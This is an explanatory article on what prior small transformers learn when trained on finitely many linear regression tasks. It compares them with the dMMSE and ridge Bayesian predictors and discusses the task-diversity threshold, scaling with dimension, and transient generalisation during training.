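# Which prior does a transformer learn from a finite set of regression tasks?

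## What two Bayesian predictors is the transformer compared with?

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to carry out a task from examples in its input, called the prompt, without any change to its weights. If a prompt contains three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, a language model will often produce the fourth translation, even though nobody trained it specifically on that exercise. Most such models are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence of items and produce an output at every position.

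It is hard to find out what procedure a language model applies to its examples, because text corpora do not list the tasks they contain and most tasks have no formula for the best possible answer to check the model against. Linear regression has neither problem, so several groups have trained small transformers from scratch on only regression tasks.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes the general form of such a problem. A prompt is a sequence of input-output pairs followed by a query, (x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N, x_query). One unknown function produced every output from its input, and the model must predict the output for the query. By this description, ordinary least squares is also an in-context learner, because it takes a small dataset and a query and returns a prediction. Unlike least squares, the transformer learns its procedure by training on many prompts.

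The linear case goes back to *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which used functions y = w·x in 20 dimensions and drew a new vector w from a Gaussian distribution for every prompt. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) found that trained transformers match different regression algorithms depending on the capacity of the model and the noise in the data. This early work used an unlimited supply of vectors, so the training distribution already covered every regression problem. In that setting, a model that has fitted its training distribution perfectly makes the same predictions as one that has learned a general method for regression, so the two can't be told apart by their predictions.

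Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made the two predictors differ by using a finite set of vectors in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

### Finitely many tasks, unlimited prompts

Here, a task is one regression vector w with D coordinates. Before training, Raventós and colleagues draw M such vectors, w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾, independently from N(0, I), the standard Gaussian in D dimensions, where every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. The M vectors stay fixed throughout training. They are the pretraining task set, M is the task diversity, and N(0, I) is the generating distribution.

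Each training prompt uses one task. The procedure picks one of the M vectors with equal probability, draws K fresh inputs x₁, …, x_K from N(0, I), and computes the targets

y_k = w·x_k + ε_k,

where the noise ε_k is a fresh Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance σ². The vector w does not itself appear in the prompt, which is why papers call it latent. In the standard setting D = 8, K = 16 and σ² = 0.25. The quantity w·x_k has a variance of about 8 across tasks and inputs, so the noise is slight: its variance is one thirty-second of the signal's.

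The transformer predicts each y_k from the first k − 1 complete pairs and the input x_k. A full prompt therefore contains K regression problems, with between 0 and K − 1 examples each. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes the encoding. Every input and every target becomes a separate item in the sequence, a list of D + 1 numbers. An input is written as a zero followed by its coordinates, and a target as its value followed by zeros. The model's prediction for y_k is the first number it outputs at the position of x_k, and training ignores the other outputs.

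The training loss is the squared error of these predictions, averaged over the K positions and over prompts:

L(f) = E[ (1/K) Σ_k (f(S_k) − y_k)² ],

where S_k stands for the context at position k, that is, the earlier pairs together with x_k. Scoring every position matters more than it may seem to. Carroll and colleagues point out that, given enough examples, many regression methods arrive at the same answer, so the early positions carry much of the evidence about which method a model has.

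There are M tasks, but there is no limit on the number of prompts. Raventós and colleagues train their main model for 500,000 steps with 256 prompts per step, which makes 128 million prompts, each with its own inputs and noise. With M = 1,024, that is 125,000 prompts per task. Storing prompts would not help the model, because only the M task vectors recur during training. In this literature, a memorising model is one that has somehow stored those vectors in its weights and treats each new prompt as an instance of one of them. It can do this on prompts that never occurred in training, so the usual test for overfitting, which compares the loss on old and fresh data, would not reveal it.

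### Why the best prediction is a posterior mean

The loss has an exact minimum, and finding it takes one fact about squared error. Fix a context S_k. Many combinations of task and noise could have produced it, so the target y_k remains uncertain, with some mean and some variance given the context. A predictor that outputs the number f has expected squared error

E[(f − y_k)² | S_k] = (f − E[y_k | S_k])² + Var(y_k | S_k).

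The second term does not depend on f. The first term is zero when f equals the conditional mean of y_k, and positive otherwise. The loss is an average of such errors over contexts and positions, so a predictor that always outputs the conditional mean attains the lowest possible loss.

The noise ε_k has mean zero and is independent of everything before it. Hence E[y_k | S_k] = E[w | S_k]·x_k, and the whole problem comes down to estimating w. The best estimate is the average of w over its posterior distribution, which is the distribution of w once one has taken the examples into account. Bayes' rule yields it:

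p(w | S_k) ∝ p(w) · exp( −(1/2σ²) Σ_{j<k} (y_j − w·x_j)² ).

The exponential factor is the likelihood, which is large when w fits the examples well and falls quickly as the squared errors grow. The other factor, p(w), is the prior, the distribution of tasks before any examples are seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the same result for learning over tasks in general. If training samples tasks from some prior, the optimal model approximates Bayesian prediction under that prior. In-context learning is then "amortized" inference, meaning that the model learns the prediction rule once, during training, and reuses it for every later prompt.

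Both Bayesian predictors use the same likelihood and differ only in their prior. The two natural choices of prior are the set of M tasks used in the training prompts and the Gaussian from which those tasks were drawn.

Suppose first that the prior puts probability 1/M on each of the M stored vectors and none anywhere else. The posterior is then also confined to those M vectors, and its mean is a weighted average of them:

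ŵ = Σ_i p_i w⁽ⁱ⁾, with p_i proportional to exp( −(1/2σ²) Σ_{j<k} (y_j − w⁽ⁱ⁾·x_j)² )

and the weights p_i summing to one. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. At the first position there are no examples, all weights equal 1/M, and the estimate is the plain average of the stored vectors. As examples accumulate, the weight moves to whichever stored vectors fit them best. Since this prior is the true distribution of tasks in the training prompts, dMMSE is the predictor that minimises the training loss, and it does so at every finite M.

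Now let the prior be N(0, I), whose density is proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2). Multiplying it by the likelihood gives a posterior density proportional to

exp( −(1/2σ²) [ Σ_{j<k} (y_j − w·x_j)² + σ²‖w‖² ] ).

The expression in the exponent is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian sits at its peak. Finding the mean therefore amounts to minimising the bracket, which is a sum of squared errors plus a penalty of σ² times the squared length of w. That is ridge regression. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs so far and y the list of their targets. Setting the gradient to zero gives

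ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

The penalty equals σ² because it is the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance, and the prior variance is 1. The estimate is zero at the first position. The formula contains none of the M vectors, so the estimate can be computed without knowing the pretraining task set.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, give the pair more general names, the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor. Both are Bayes predictors and can be defined for any family of tasks. The memorising predictor's prior is the finite set of training tasks, and the generalising predictor's prior is the distribution those tasks were drawn from. For linear regression these are dMMSE and ridge. Both use the examples in the prompt, dMMSE to choose among stored answers and ridge to work out an answer, although some papers reserve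 "in-context learning" for the second kind of behaviour.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call generalisation in this setting "rather paradoxical". Training that fully minimised the loss would produce dMMSE, which cannot recognise a task outside its training set. If a trained transformer solves new tasks as ridge does, it has therefore failed to minimise its training loss.

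### A case with two tasks

A one-dimensional example with two stored tasks, w = +1 and w = −1, and noise variance 0.25 shows the difference. The two values have mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard Gaussian, so the typical size of w is the same under both priors, and they differ only in which values of w they allow.

Suppose the prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5. The task +1 misses the target by 0.5 and the task −1 misses it by 1.5. With 1/(2σ²) = 2, their likelihoods are exp(−0.5) and exp(−4.5). The first is e⁴, or about 55, times larger, so +1 gets a weight of 0.982 and −1 gets 0.018. The dMMSE estimate is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.96. Ridge divides the sum of the products xy by the sum of the squares x² plus the penalty, which gives 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

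Next suppose the same example occurs ten times. Real data would scatter around 0.5, but repeating one value simplifies the arithmetic. The dMMSE estimate becomes tanh(20), which is 1 to many decimal places, and the ridge estimate becomes 5/10.25 = 0.49. The table also includes a prompt with y = 1 instead of y = 0.5, which a stored task fits exactly.

| Examples in the prompt | dMMSE estimate of w | Ridge estimate of w |
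|---|---|---|
| one, with x = 1, y = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| ten, with x = 1, y = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| one, with x = 1, y = 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ten, with x = 1, y = 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In the first two rows, the data support w = 0.5, and ridge moves towards it while dMMSE moves away. The weights in dMMSE depend only on how well the stored tasks fit compared with each other. Because +1 fits better than −1, dMMSE puts more weight on +1 as examples accumulate, even though neither fits well, rather than converging to 0.5.

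In the last two rows, the task is a stored one, and dMMSE has the advantage. It identifies the task from a single example, while ridge pulls its estimate towards zero and is still about 0.02 short of the answer after ten. The advantage is greater in eight dimensions, where ridge has to estimate eight unknown numbers and each example supplies one noisy equation. dMMSE only has to distinguish between stored vectors, and two random ones are typically so far apart that a single example favours the right one by a geometric average factor of e³². A few examples are usually enough to pick one vector out of a thousand.

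### How many tasks before the two predictors agree?

The dMMSE estimate differs clearly from the ridge estimate when there are two stored tasks, but converges to it as the number of tasks M grows with the prompt held fixed. The dMMSE estimate is a ratio whose numerator sums the likelihood times w over the stored tasks and whose denominator sums the likelihood alone. Dividing both by M turns them into averages over independent draws from the Gaussian. By the law of large numbers, these averages tend to the corresponding integrals, whose ratio is the posterior mean under the Gaussian prior, which is the ridge estimate. Carroll and colleagues state the result as convergence with probability one for a fixed context. They add that for every finite M, specialising to the M tasks can still lower the training loss below ridge's.

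The value of M at which dMMSE starts to match ridge matters because, if the two already matched at the task diversities in the experiments, a transformer that behaves like ridge could be following either prior.

Comparing volumes gives a rough estimate of how many stored tasks dMMSE needs to approximate ridge. The Gaussian prior has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Sixteen examples with noise variance 0.25, if they cover all directions evenly, reduce the variance in each direction to 1/(1 + 16/0.25) = 1/65, and so the standard deviation to about 1/8. In eight dimensions, the posterior then occupies about (1/8)⁸ = 1/2²⁴ of the prior's volume. To approximate ridge, dMMSE needs stored tasks inside that region. With far fewer than 2²⁴ tasks (about 17 million), the region is usually empty, and dMMSE uses the nearest task outside it.

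In the language of information theory, a prompt of K examples carries at most about

(D/2)·log₂(1 + K/σ²)

bits about w, which comes to 4 × log₂(65) ≈ 24 bits. The two predictors agree on full prompts only when M is somewhere near 2²⁴. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate made here, not a published result. Random inputs do not cover all directions evenly, and averaging over them lowers the figure to about 22 bits. The last prediction in a prompt also has fifteen complete pairs to work with, not sixteen, though that hardly matters.

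A theorem about importance sampling supports this heuristic. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution by weighting samples from another. dMMSE does this by weighting the stored tasks, which are samples from the Gaussian prior, by their likelihoods to estimate an average under the posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of samples required is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sampling distribution to the target, a measure of how far apart the two are. Averaged over prompts, the divergence between the Gaussian posterior and its prior equals the information that the prompt carries about w, which is the quantity in the formula above.

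Even with the theorem, the estimate is only rough. The theorem is sharp when the logarithm of the density ratio varies little around its mean, but in eight dimensions that logarithm varies by a few bits. The theorem's lower bound also applies to the hardest quantity one might average, which may not be w. A required M of 2²¹ or 2²⁶ would not be very surprising, but one of 2¹⁴ would be.

Raventós and colleagues provide a partial check on this estimate. They computed the distance between dMMSE and ridge on new tasks at M = 2²⁰, the largest task diversity in their experiments, and found that it grew significantly as they raised the dimension from 8 to 32. This is consistent with the estimate. They set K = 2D and increased the noise to hold the signal-to-noise ratio constant, so K/σ² stays at 64 and the estimate is about three bits per dimension, or 24 bits at D = 8, 48 at D = 16 and 96 at D =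 32. Their appendix lists noise variances of 0.5, 0.707, 0.866 and 1 for dimensions 8, 16, 24 and 32, but these agree with the variance of 0.25 in their main text, and with a constant ratio, only if they are standard deviations. Having 2²⁰ tasks corresponds to 20 bits, which is slightly below the estimate for D = 8 and far below the estimate for D = 32.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), a theoretical study of a simplified transformer, gives a second explanation for the exponential growth. dMMSE is a kernel smoother, a method that averages stored points with weights that fall off as a Gaussian around each. Such methods are known to suffer from the curse of dimensionality, and dMMSE needs a number of stored tasks exponential in the dimension to reach a given error on new tasks. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) studies the same kind of problem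 with a different measure of divergence, and shows that the target and sampling distributions become increasingly different in the limits where the noise shrinks or the dimension grows.

So over a wide range of M, dMMSE and ridge differ and dMMSE has the lower training loss. The transformers were measured to switch to ridge near 2¹⁴ tasks at D = 8, well within that range.

### Comparing a model with the two predictors

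A trained transformer, dMMSE and ridge are all functions from contexts to predictions, so we can run them on the same prompts and compare their outputs without knowing how the transformer computes its predictions. A later section discusses whether matching one of these predictors is enough to say that the transformer has a prior.

There are two kinds of test prompt. A seen-task prompt uses one of the M training tasks, with new inputs and new noise. A new-task prompt uses a new w drawn from the Gaussian. dMMSE has the lowest possible expected error on seen-task prompts, and ridge has the lowest on new-task prompts.

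The simplest measurement is the loss on prompts from seen tasks and on prompts from new ones. A memoriser does well on seen tasks and badly on new ones, while ridge has no such gap. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* derives a single formula for ridge's error on both kinds of prompt, in a limit where the dimension, the prompt length and the number of tasks grow together. It also proposes new-task error minus seen-task error as a measure of how far a model has failed to generalise across tasks.

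Losses are a blunt instrument, however, since two models can have the same average error and still disagree on individual prompts. Raventós and colleagues accordingly measure the distance between predictions directly. For a model f and a reference predictor g, it is

Δ(f, g) = E[ (1/KD) Σ_k (f(S_k) − g(S_k))² ],

the mean squared difference between their outputs over all K positions, divided by the dimension. The expectation runs over prompts of one kind or the other, so each pair of predictors has two distances, one on seen tasks and one on new tasks. Dividing by D puts different dimensions on a common scale, because the variance of the targets grows in proportion to D. A distance of 0 means that the two functions agree on essentially every prompt of that kind. A distance near 1 means that they differ by about as much as the targets themselves vary.

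How well a distance shows which predictor the model is closer to depends on the test prompts. On a seen-task prompt, both estimates converge on the true w as examples accumulate, as the last row of the table shows, so a model close to one of them at late positions is also close to the other. Carroll and colleagues note that the estimates differ particularly at early positions, especially when there are no more examples than dimensions. On a new-task prompt, the estimates keep differing because ridge converges on the true w while dMMSE stays at a nearby stored vector.

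Wurgaft and colleagues condense the comparison into one number. Write d for a distance between predictions, h for the trained model, and let "gen" and "mem" stand for the generalising and memorising predictors. Their relative distance is

d_rel = (r + 1)/2, where r = [d(h, gen) − d(h, mem)] / d(gen, mem).

The measure equals 0 when the model coincides with the generalising predictor, ridge, and 1 when it coincides with the memorising one, dMMSE. In the two-task example, after one example with y = 0.5, the ridge estimate was 0.40 and the dMMSE estimate was 0.96. If the measure were applied to that single estimate, with ordinary distance, a model that answered 0.54 would score 0.25, because its answer is a quarter of the way from ridge to dMMSE.

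A model that answered −1 would have a relative distance of 0, the same as ridge regression, even though it is far from both predictors. Relative distance shows only which of the two predictors is closer, not whether either is close. Wurgaft and colleagues also report absolute distances, for this or a similar reason. A claim that a transformer "is doing ridge regression" requires its absolute distance from ridge regression to be small.

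## How many training tasks does it take before a transformer behaves like ridge regression?

Raventós and colleagues trained the same network many times, varying the number of tasks M up to 2²⁰, or about a million. They kept the regression problem at its standard setting (D = 8, K = 16, σ² = 0.25). The network is a smaller version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It has 8 layers with 2 attention heads each, and it represents each item of the sequence as a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. It has about 1.6 million weights by the usual count for this architecture.

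Every run started from random weights and lasted 500,000 steps of 256 prompts. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose steadily during the first half of training and fell during the second. Its peak was the largest of three values at which training remained stable, 0.001 in almost all runs. Each trained model was then compared with dMMSE and ridge on both kinds of test prompt.

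### The drift away from dMMSE

With up to about 2⁶ = 64 training tasks, the transformer memorises the tasks almost perfectly. Its loss on seen tasks stays close to that of dMMSE, which is the lowest possible, while its loss on new tasks is well above ridge's.

Beyond 64 tasks, the transformer's loss on seen tasks rises above dMMSE's and approaches ridge's. Its loss on new tasks also approaches ridge's. dMMSE must approach ridge too as M grows, but it does so much more slowly. A transformer trained on a few thousand tasks therefore does better than dMMSE on new tasks and worse on the tasks it was trained on, which are the only ones the training loss measures.

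The drift is gradual, and these curves alone don't show why it happens. Every run uses 128 million training prompts, so the number of prompts per task falls as M grows, from two million with 64 tasks to about 7,800 with 2¹⁴ and only 122 with 2²⁰. The models with many tasks could simply have had too little practice on each one to memorise it, in which case the number of tasks itself would not be the cause. If so, more training data should move them all back towards dMMSE.

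### What defines the threshold

Raventós and colleagues tested this by raising the number of sequences per task while keeping the number of tasks, M, fixed. They trained for 500,000 steps with batch sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024 prompts.

As one would expect, for smaller values of M, training on more sequences from the same tasks moves the transformer's predictions on seen tasks closer to dMMSE. Between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, it also moves them away from ridge, on both seen and new tasks. The move away from ridge reverses between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and beyond that point, training on more sequences brings the predictions closer to ridge on both seen and new tasks.

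| Tasks (M) | Sequences per task at batch size 256 | Sequences per task at batch size 1,024 | Effect of the extra data on the distance from ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 125,000 | 500,000 | increases |
| 2¹⁴ | 7,800 | 31,000 | increases |
| 2¹⁵ | 3,900 | 15,600 | decreases |
| 2²⁰ | 122 | 488 | decreases |

The task diversity threshold is the value of M at which this reversal happens. To find it, one plots the distance from ridge on new-task prompts against M, with one curve for each amount of data. The curves cross at the threshold, and the curve for more data is higher to the left of it and lower to the right. After the first experiment, Raventós and colleagues used only two curves, for batch sizes 256 and 512.

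A larger batch gives the model more data, but it also makes each update less noisy, so the reversal might have come from the less noisy updates. Two checks provide evidence against this. Doubling the number of steps to a million at batch size 256 gives a crossing at the same number of tasks. Three models trained on the same total of 128 million prompts, in batches of 128, 256 and 512, also behaved identically at every M, so within this range the results depend on the number of sequences and not on how they are divided into batches.

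The reversal rules out the simple form of the sceptic's explanation, in which sequences per task alone decide whether a model moves towards ridge or away from it. When the batch size rises from 256 to 512, a model with 2¹⁴ tasks goes from about 7,800 to 15,600 sequences per task and moves away from ridge. A model with 2¹⁵ tasks goes through the same increase when the batch size rises from 512 to 1,024, but it moves towards ridge. It remains possible that models with more tasks need more sequences per task, and that those above the threshold would turn back towards dMMSE with much more training than they received.

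Data per task may still explain a good part of the drift. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates the two factors in a different family of tasks. When the total amount of data is fixed, so that each added task leaves less for the others, the model switches from retrieving known tasks to a more general procedure as the number of tasks grows. When the amount of data per task stays constant, the model keeps retrieving known tasks at two, four and eight tasks. The paper concludes that the switch is caused by the shrinking data per task, not the task count. That range is short, though, since the switch happens at between five and nine tasks, depending on the width of the network. The paper's finding is compatible with the threshold, because the paper examines which procedure a model has at the end of training, while the threshold concerns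 the direction in which more data moves the model.

A transformer trained on fewer tasks than the threshold of 2¹⁴ can already be far from dMMSE. At 2¹⁰ tasks it clearly beats dMMSE on new problems, even though more data would bring it closer to dMMSE. The transformer therefore starts to generalise below the threshold, and reaching the threshold does not mean that it matches ridge exactly.

Raventós and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the reversal. If more data pushes models on one side towards dMMSE and models on the other side towards ridge, the gradual shift between the two should steepen, and become a jump with unlimited sequences per task. They call this an algorithmic phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. They are extrapolating from a fourfold increase in data. The crossing stayed in place when they tested an eightfold increase in a smaller network, with runs of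 2 million steps, which gives the extrapolation some support but is still far from unlimited data.

### Comparison with the point where the predictors merge

By the earlier estimate, dMMSE starts to resemble ridge only near 2²⁴ tasks, or about 2²² after allowing for random inputs. The transformer starts moving towards ridge at less than a hundredth of even the lower number.

Comparing distances leads to the same conclusion. Take a new task of typical length, √8. Based on the Gaussian density, the nearest of M = 2¹⁵ stored tasks is about 0.95 away, while the ridge estimate is typically off by only about 0.5 after fifteen examples. dMMSE can't do much better than the nearest stored task, so its error on new tasks is about twice ridge's in distance and about four times in squared distance. Adding tasks helps slowly, because in eight dimensions the distance to the nearest one shrinks with the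 eighth root of M. Reducing it from 0.95 to 0.5 takes several million tasks, which is close to the earlier estimate. Both estimates are back-of-the-envelope figures, not published ones.

At the threshold, dMMSE still does significantly worse than ridge on new tasks, but the transformer does not. So the transformer's resemblance to ridge can't be explained by it memorising so many tasks that its predictions become indistinguishable from ridge's. Storing blurred versions of the tasks doesn't explain it either, because with 2¹³ or more tasks the transformer also outperforms a dMMSE predictor with optimal blurring.

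### Tasks between the seen ones

New tasks drawn from the Gaussian vary in how close they happen to lie to a stored one. For a more controlled comparison, Raventós and colleagues took two seen tasks, w_i and w_j, and tested the model on a path of tasks between them:

w_α = ½(‖w_i‖ + ‖w_j‖) · [α w_i + (1 − α) w_j] / ‖α w_i + (1 − α) w_j‖, for α from 0 to 1.

The fraction gives the direction, and the factor in front sets the length to the average of the two original lengths. Without this factor, the tasks in the middle of the path would be too short, because two random vectors in eight dimensions are roughly at right angles and their plain average has only about 0.7 times their length. A model could then do well on those tasks just by predicting small numbers. The path starts and ends at training tasks, and the task in the middle is new and, on average, far from both.

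They averaged the loss over many pairs at three task diversities. With 2⁵ tasks, the transformer matches dMMSE along the whole path and does worse than ridge in the middle. With 2¹⁰ tasks, it beats dMMSE in the middle but doesn't yet reach ridge. With 2¹⁵, just above the threshold, it does as well as ridge even in the middle. dMMSE fails on the middle tasks at all three diversities.

The run with 2¹⁰ tasks is perhaps the most informative of the three because the model matches neither predictor. In this range, describing the model as simply "memorising" or "generalising" would be misleading.

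### More dimensions

If the transformer became ridge-like only because its stored tasks filled the space, its threshold would grow with the dimension D as fast as the number of tasks dMMSE needs to become ridge-like. Raventós and colleagues measured the transformer's threshold for D = 8, 16 and 32. They used a larger network for all three, with 12 layers, width 256 and 4 heads, because it had to be able to perform ridge regression in 32 dimensions.

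The transformer's threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks at D = 8, 2¹⁵ at D = 16 and 2¹⁶ at D = 32, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. The estimated point where the predictors merge rises much faster, from about 2²⁴ tasks at D = 8 to about 2⁹⁶ at D = 32, which is more than any training set will contain.

At M = 2²⁰, the transformer's distance from ridge on new tasks hardly depends on the dimension, unlike dMMSE's.

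Raventós and colleagues call the threshold's growth with dimension "approximately" linear, and their evidence is too coarse to establish the exact rate. They have three data points, and the values of M they tested are so far apart that each threshold is located only roughly. Somewhat faster growth, such as with the square of the dimension, might be hard to rule out. Exponential growth at anything like dMMSE's rate is much easier to rule out, because it would have put the threshold at D = 32 far outside the range of the experiment.

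### Averaging the weights of two models

All of these tests compare outputs. Raventós and colleagues also ran one that looks at the weights. For two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they computed the loss barrier,

L((θ₁ + θ₂)/2) − [L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]/2,

which is the loss of a network with the averaged weights, minus the average loss of the two originals. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one, because the same computation can sit in different places in each. A barrier near zero suggests that the two networks lie in the same region of low loss and have arrived at compatible solutions.

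For this test they used a small network with 4 layers, width 64 and 2 heads. At each M they trained four copies that shared their initial weights, inputs and noise and differed only in the tasks. They trained four more with unlimited diversity, where every prompt has a freshly drawn task. That gives 16 pairs of a finite and an unlimited model at each M, and 6 pairs of unlimited models for comparison. L was the finite model's training loss on its own M tasks.

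With about 2¹³ (8,192) or more tasks, a model trained repeatedly on the same set ends up near a model that never trains on the same task twice. The barrier between them is small, meaning that the loss rises little at the midpoint of the path from one to the other, even for the loss that memorising would minimise. This fits the claim that the two models have learned the same procedure.

This evidence is weaker than it may look, because the networks share initial weights and inputs, which makes a small barrier more likely than if they had been trained independently. In addition, the small network's own threshold is near 2^11.5, or about 2,900 tasks, so the barrier becomes small somewhat after the direction of movement reverses.

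### Weight decay lowers the threshold

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if they reduce the loss enough to offset the shrinking. When Raventós and colleagues increased its strength over three orders of magnitude, the threshold fell consistently.

Stronger weight decay lowers the threshold, which is the number of tasks at which extra data starts to move a model towards ridge. Above the threshold, though, models with more weight decay end up further from ridge than models with less.

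From this result, Raventós and colleagues suggest an explanation for the threshold in runs without weight decay. Training by gradient steps may itself favour some solutions over others, an effect known as implicit regularisation, and this preference might keep the model at ridge when dMMSE would have a lower loss. The suggestion is reasonable, but the experiment shows only that an explicit penalty can move the threshold. It doesn't directly test whether implicit regularisation produces it.

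### The size of the network

The transformer may instead behave like ridge regression because it lacks the capacity to memorise every task. Ridge doesn't require storing any of the M task vectors, and a network that can't store them all would have to use another method.

To test this, Raventós and colleagues widened the base network from 128 to 1,024, increasing the number of heads in proportion and keeping the depth at 8 layers. By the same count as before, this raises the number of weights from 1.6 million to about 100 million. The threshold didn't visibly move. Storage can hardly be the limit in the widest network, since 2¹⁵ tasks of eight coordinates come to about 260,000 numbers. But dMMSE also has to compare every task with the examples in the prompt, and a network's ability to do that may depend more on its number of layers than on its number of weights.

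The small network in the barrier experiment, which has half the depth and half the width of the base network, has a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, about an eighth of the base network's. It also matches ridge less well overall. Because depth and width both changed, this comparison can't separate their effects.

In other experiments, size seems to matter less as networks grow. Carroll and colleagues tried four two-layer transformers of width 128 to 512 and found that the threshold rises slightly with size. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* reports that doubling the network's width four times, from 32 to 512, moved the switch from 5.0 tasks to 6.4, 7.2, 8.3 and 8.6. The last doubling raised it by only 0.3 tasks, and the switch occurred at every width. Raventós and colleagues saw no effect from their particular way of adding capacity, but they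 do not claim that capacity is irrelevant.

### Replications, and a much lower threshold

Several later studies found the same change from one predictor to the other. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers for 100,000 steps in a range of linear regression settings and tested them on seen tasks. They found that the models moved from the memorising predictor to the generalising one as M increased, and they describe the effect as very robust across settings.

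*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) removes the noise from the targets. dMMSE then has a very simple form, because its estimate is just the stored task with the smallest squared error on the examples. The paper tests the models on tasks between seen ones, as Raventós and colleagues did. With few training tasks, the transformers do about as well as dMMSE, and with more they beat it. The paper also finds that the depth of the model and the dimension of the problem influence when transformers generalise to the whole task space. (It uses "task diversity" for something other than the number of tasks, so its transition points are not directly comparable with M.)

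The change can happen at a different M even in a similar setup. The replication by Carroll and colleagues keeps D = 8 and K = 16 and trains on a similar total, 153.6 million prompts, but its transformers follow dMMSE up to 128 tasks and ridge from 362 tasks on. The models trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two predictors, and their loss was still falling very slowly when training stopped.

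So the change comes at roughly a hundredth of the number of tasks in the original experiment, and it is much more abrupt. The original transformer leaves dMMSE at about 64 tasks and doesn't reach the threshold until 2¹⁴, which is 256 times as many. Here the whole change takes less than a threefold increase in tasks. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups locate the threshold. Carroll and colleagues look at which predictor a model resembles at the end of training, while the original group looks at the direction in which more data moves it. That can't explain the whole difference, because by Carroll and colleagues' criterion the original model with 2¹⁰ tasks would still be between the two predictors, while theirs had matched ridge at 362.

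The next table lists the thresholds. The first five rows come from Raventós and colleagues and the last from Carroll and colleagues. The numbers of weights in the first five rows follow from the usual way of counting a transformer's weights.

| Network | Weights | D | σ² | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 64 | 0.2 million | 8 | 0.25 | 2¹¹ to 2¹² |
| 8 layers, width 128 | 1.6 million | 8 | 0.25 | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ |
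| 12 layers, width 256 | 9.4 million | 8 | 0.25 | about 2¹⁴ |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 9.4 million | 16 | 0.5 | about 2¹⁵ |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 9.4 million | 32 | 1 | about 2¹⁶ |
| 2 layers, width 512 | 2.65 million | 8 | 0.125 | 128 to 362 |

These thresholds don't consistently rise with the number of weights. The two-layer network has more weights than the eight-layer one, but its threshold is by far the lowest in the table. Carroll and colleagues say they can't rule out a lack of capacity as the reason their models stop memorising at around 256 tasks. If that is the reason, the relevant capacity must be something other than the number of weights, and depth is the natural candidate.

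The amount of training data per task doesn't predict which networks behave like ridge regression either. The two-layer network with 362 tasks had trained on more than 400,000 sequences per task and still followed ridge. The eight-layer network with 2¹⁴ tasks had trained on about 7,800 sequences per task, and more data still moved it towards dMMSE.

The lower noise does not help explain the gap. With σ² = 0.125, a full prompt provides about 28 bits of information about the task by the formula used earlier, so dMMSE would need even more stored tasks to resemble ridge, on the order of 2²⁸. A transformer that follows ridge with 362 tasks therefore departs further from dMMSE than any transformer in the original experiment.

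The training setups also differ in more than depth and noise. Carroll and colleagues used batches of 1,024 prompts for 150,000 steps, and their learning rate rose to 0.003 and stayed there, whereas the original rate peaked at 0.001 and then fell. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time to find which accounts for the hundredfold gap. Carroll and colleagues caution that some of their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

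The threshold therefore depends on both the network and how it was trained. Changing the task distribution from Gaussian to Laplace left the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ for the base network, whereas a different network and training schedule lowered it a hundredfold on nearly the same regression problem. A figure such as 16,000 tasks for eight-dimensional regression applies only to a particular transformer and training run.

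## In what order do the two behaviours appear during training?

A transformer trained on an intermediate number of tasks first learns to behave like ridge regression, then moves towards dMMSE. Increasing the number of tasks shifts models in the opposite direction, from memorising to generalising. Carroll and colleagues call the early phase transient ridge. In other families of tasks, it is generally called transient generalisation.

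A single network trained with a fixed M moves from ridge towards dMMSE, but comparing separate networks at the end of training shows the opposite order as the number of tasks increases. This is because networks with more tasks take longer to move away from ridge. When training stops, the networks with few tasks have already reached dMMSE, some with more tasks are still between the two, and those with the most are still at ridge.

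### A loss that falls and then rises

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) reported the pattern in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* and called it "forgetting". Carroll and colleagues credit them with the observation. Panwar and colleagues used the same regression problem, base network and amount of training as Raventós and colleagues, and trained one network for each power of two from M = 2 to M = 2²⁰. They recorded the loss on seen and new tasks throughout training.

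With 2 to 8 tasks, the loss on new tasks never improves. It finishes no better than it started, and the network ends up at dMMSE. With 16 to 64 tasks, the new-task loss falls for a while, though never as far as the seen-task loss, and then climbs to dMMSE's level. (The paper's main text lists this group under "no forgetting", but its appendix describes the rise and says that any generalisation is gone by the end.)

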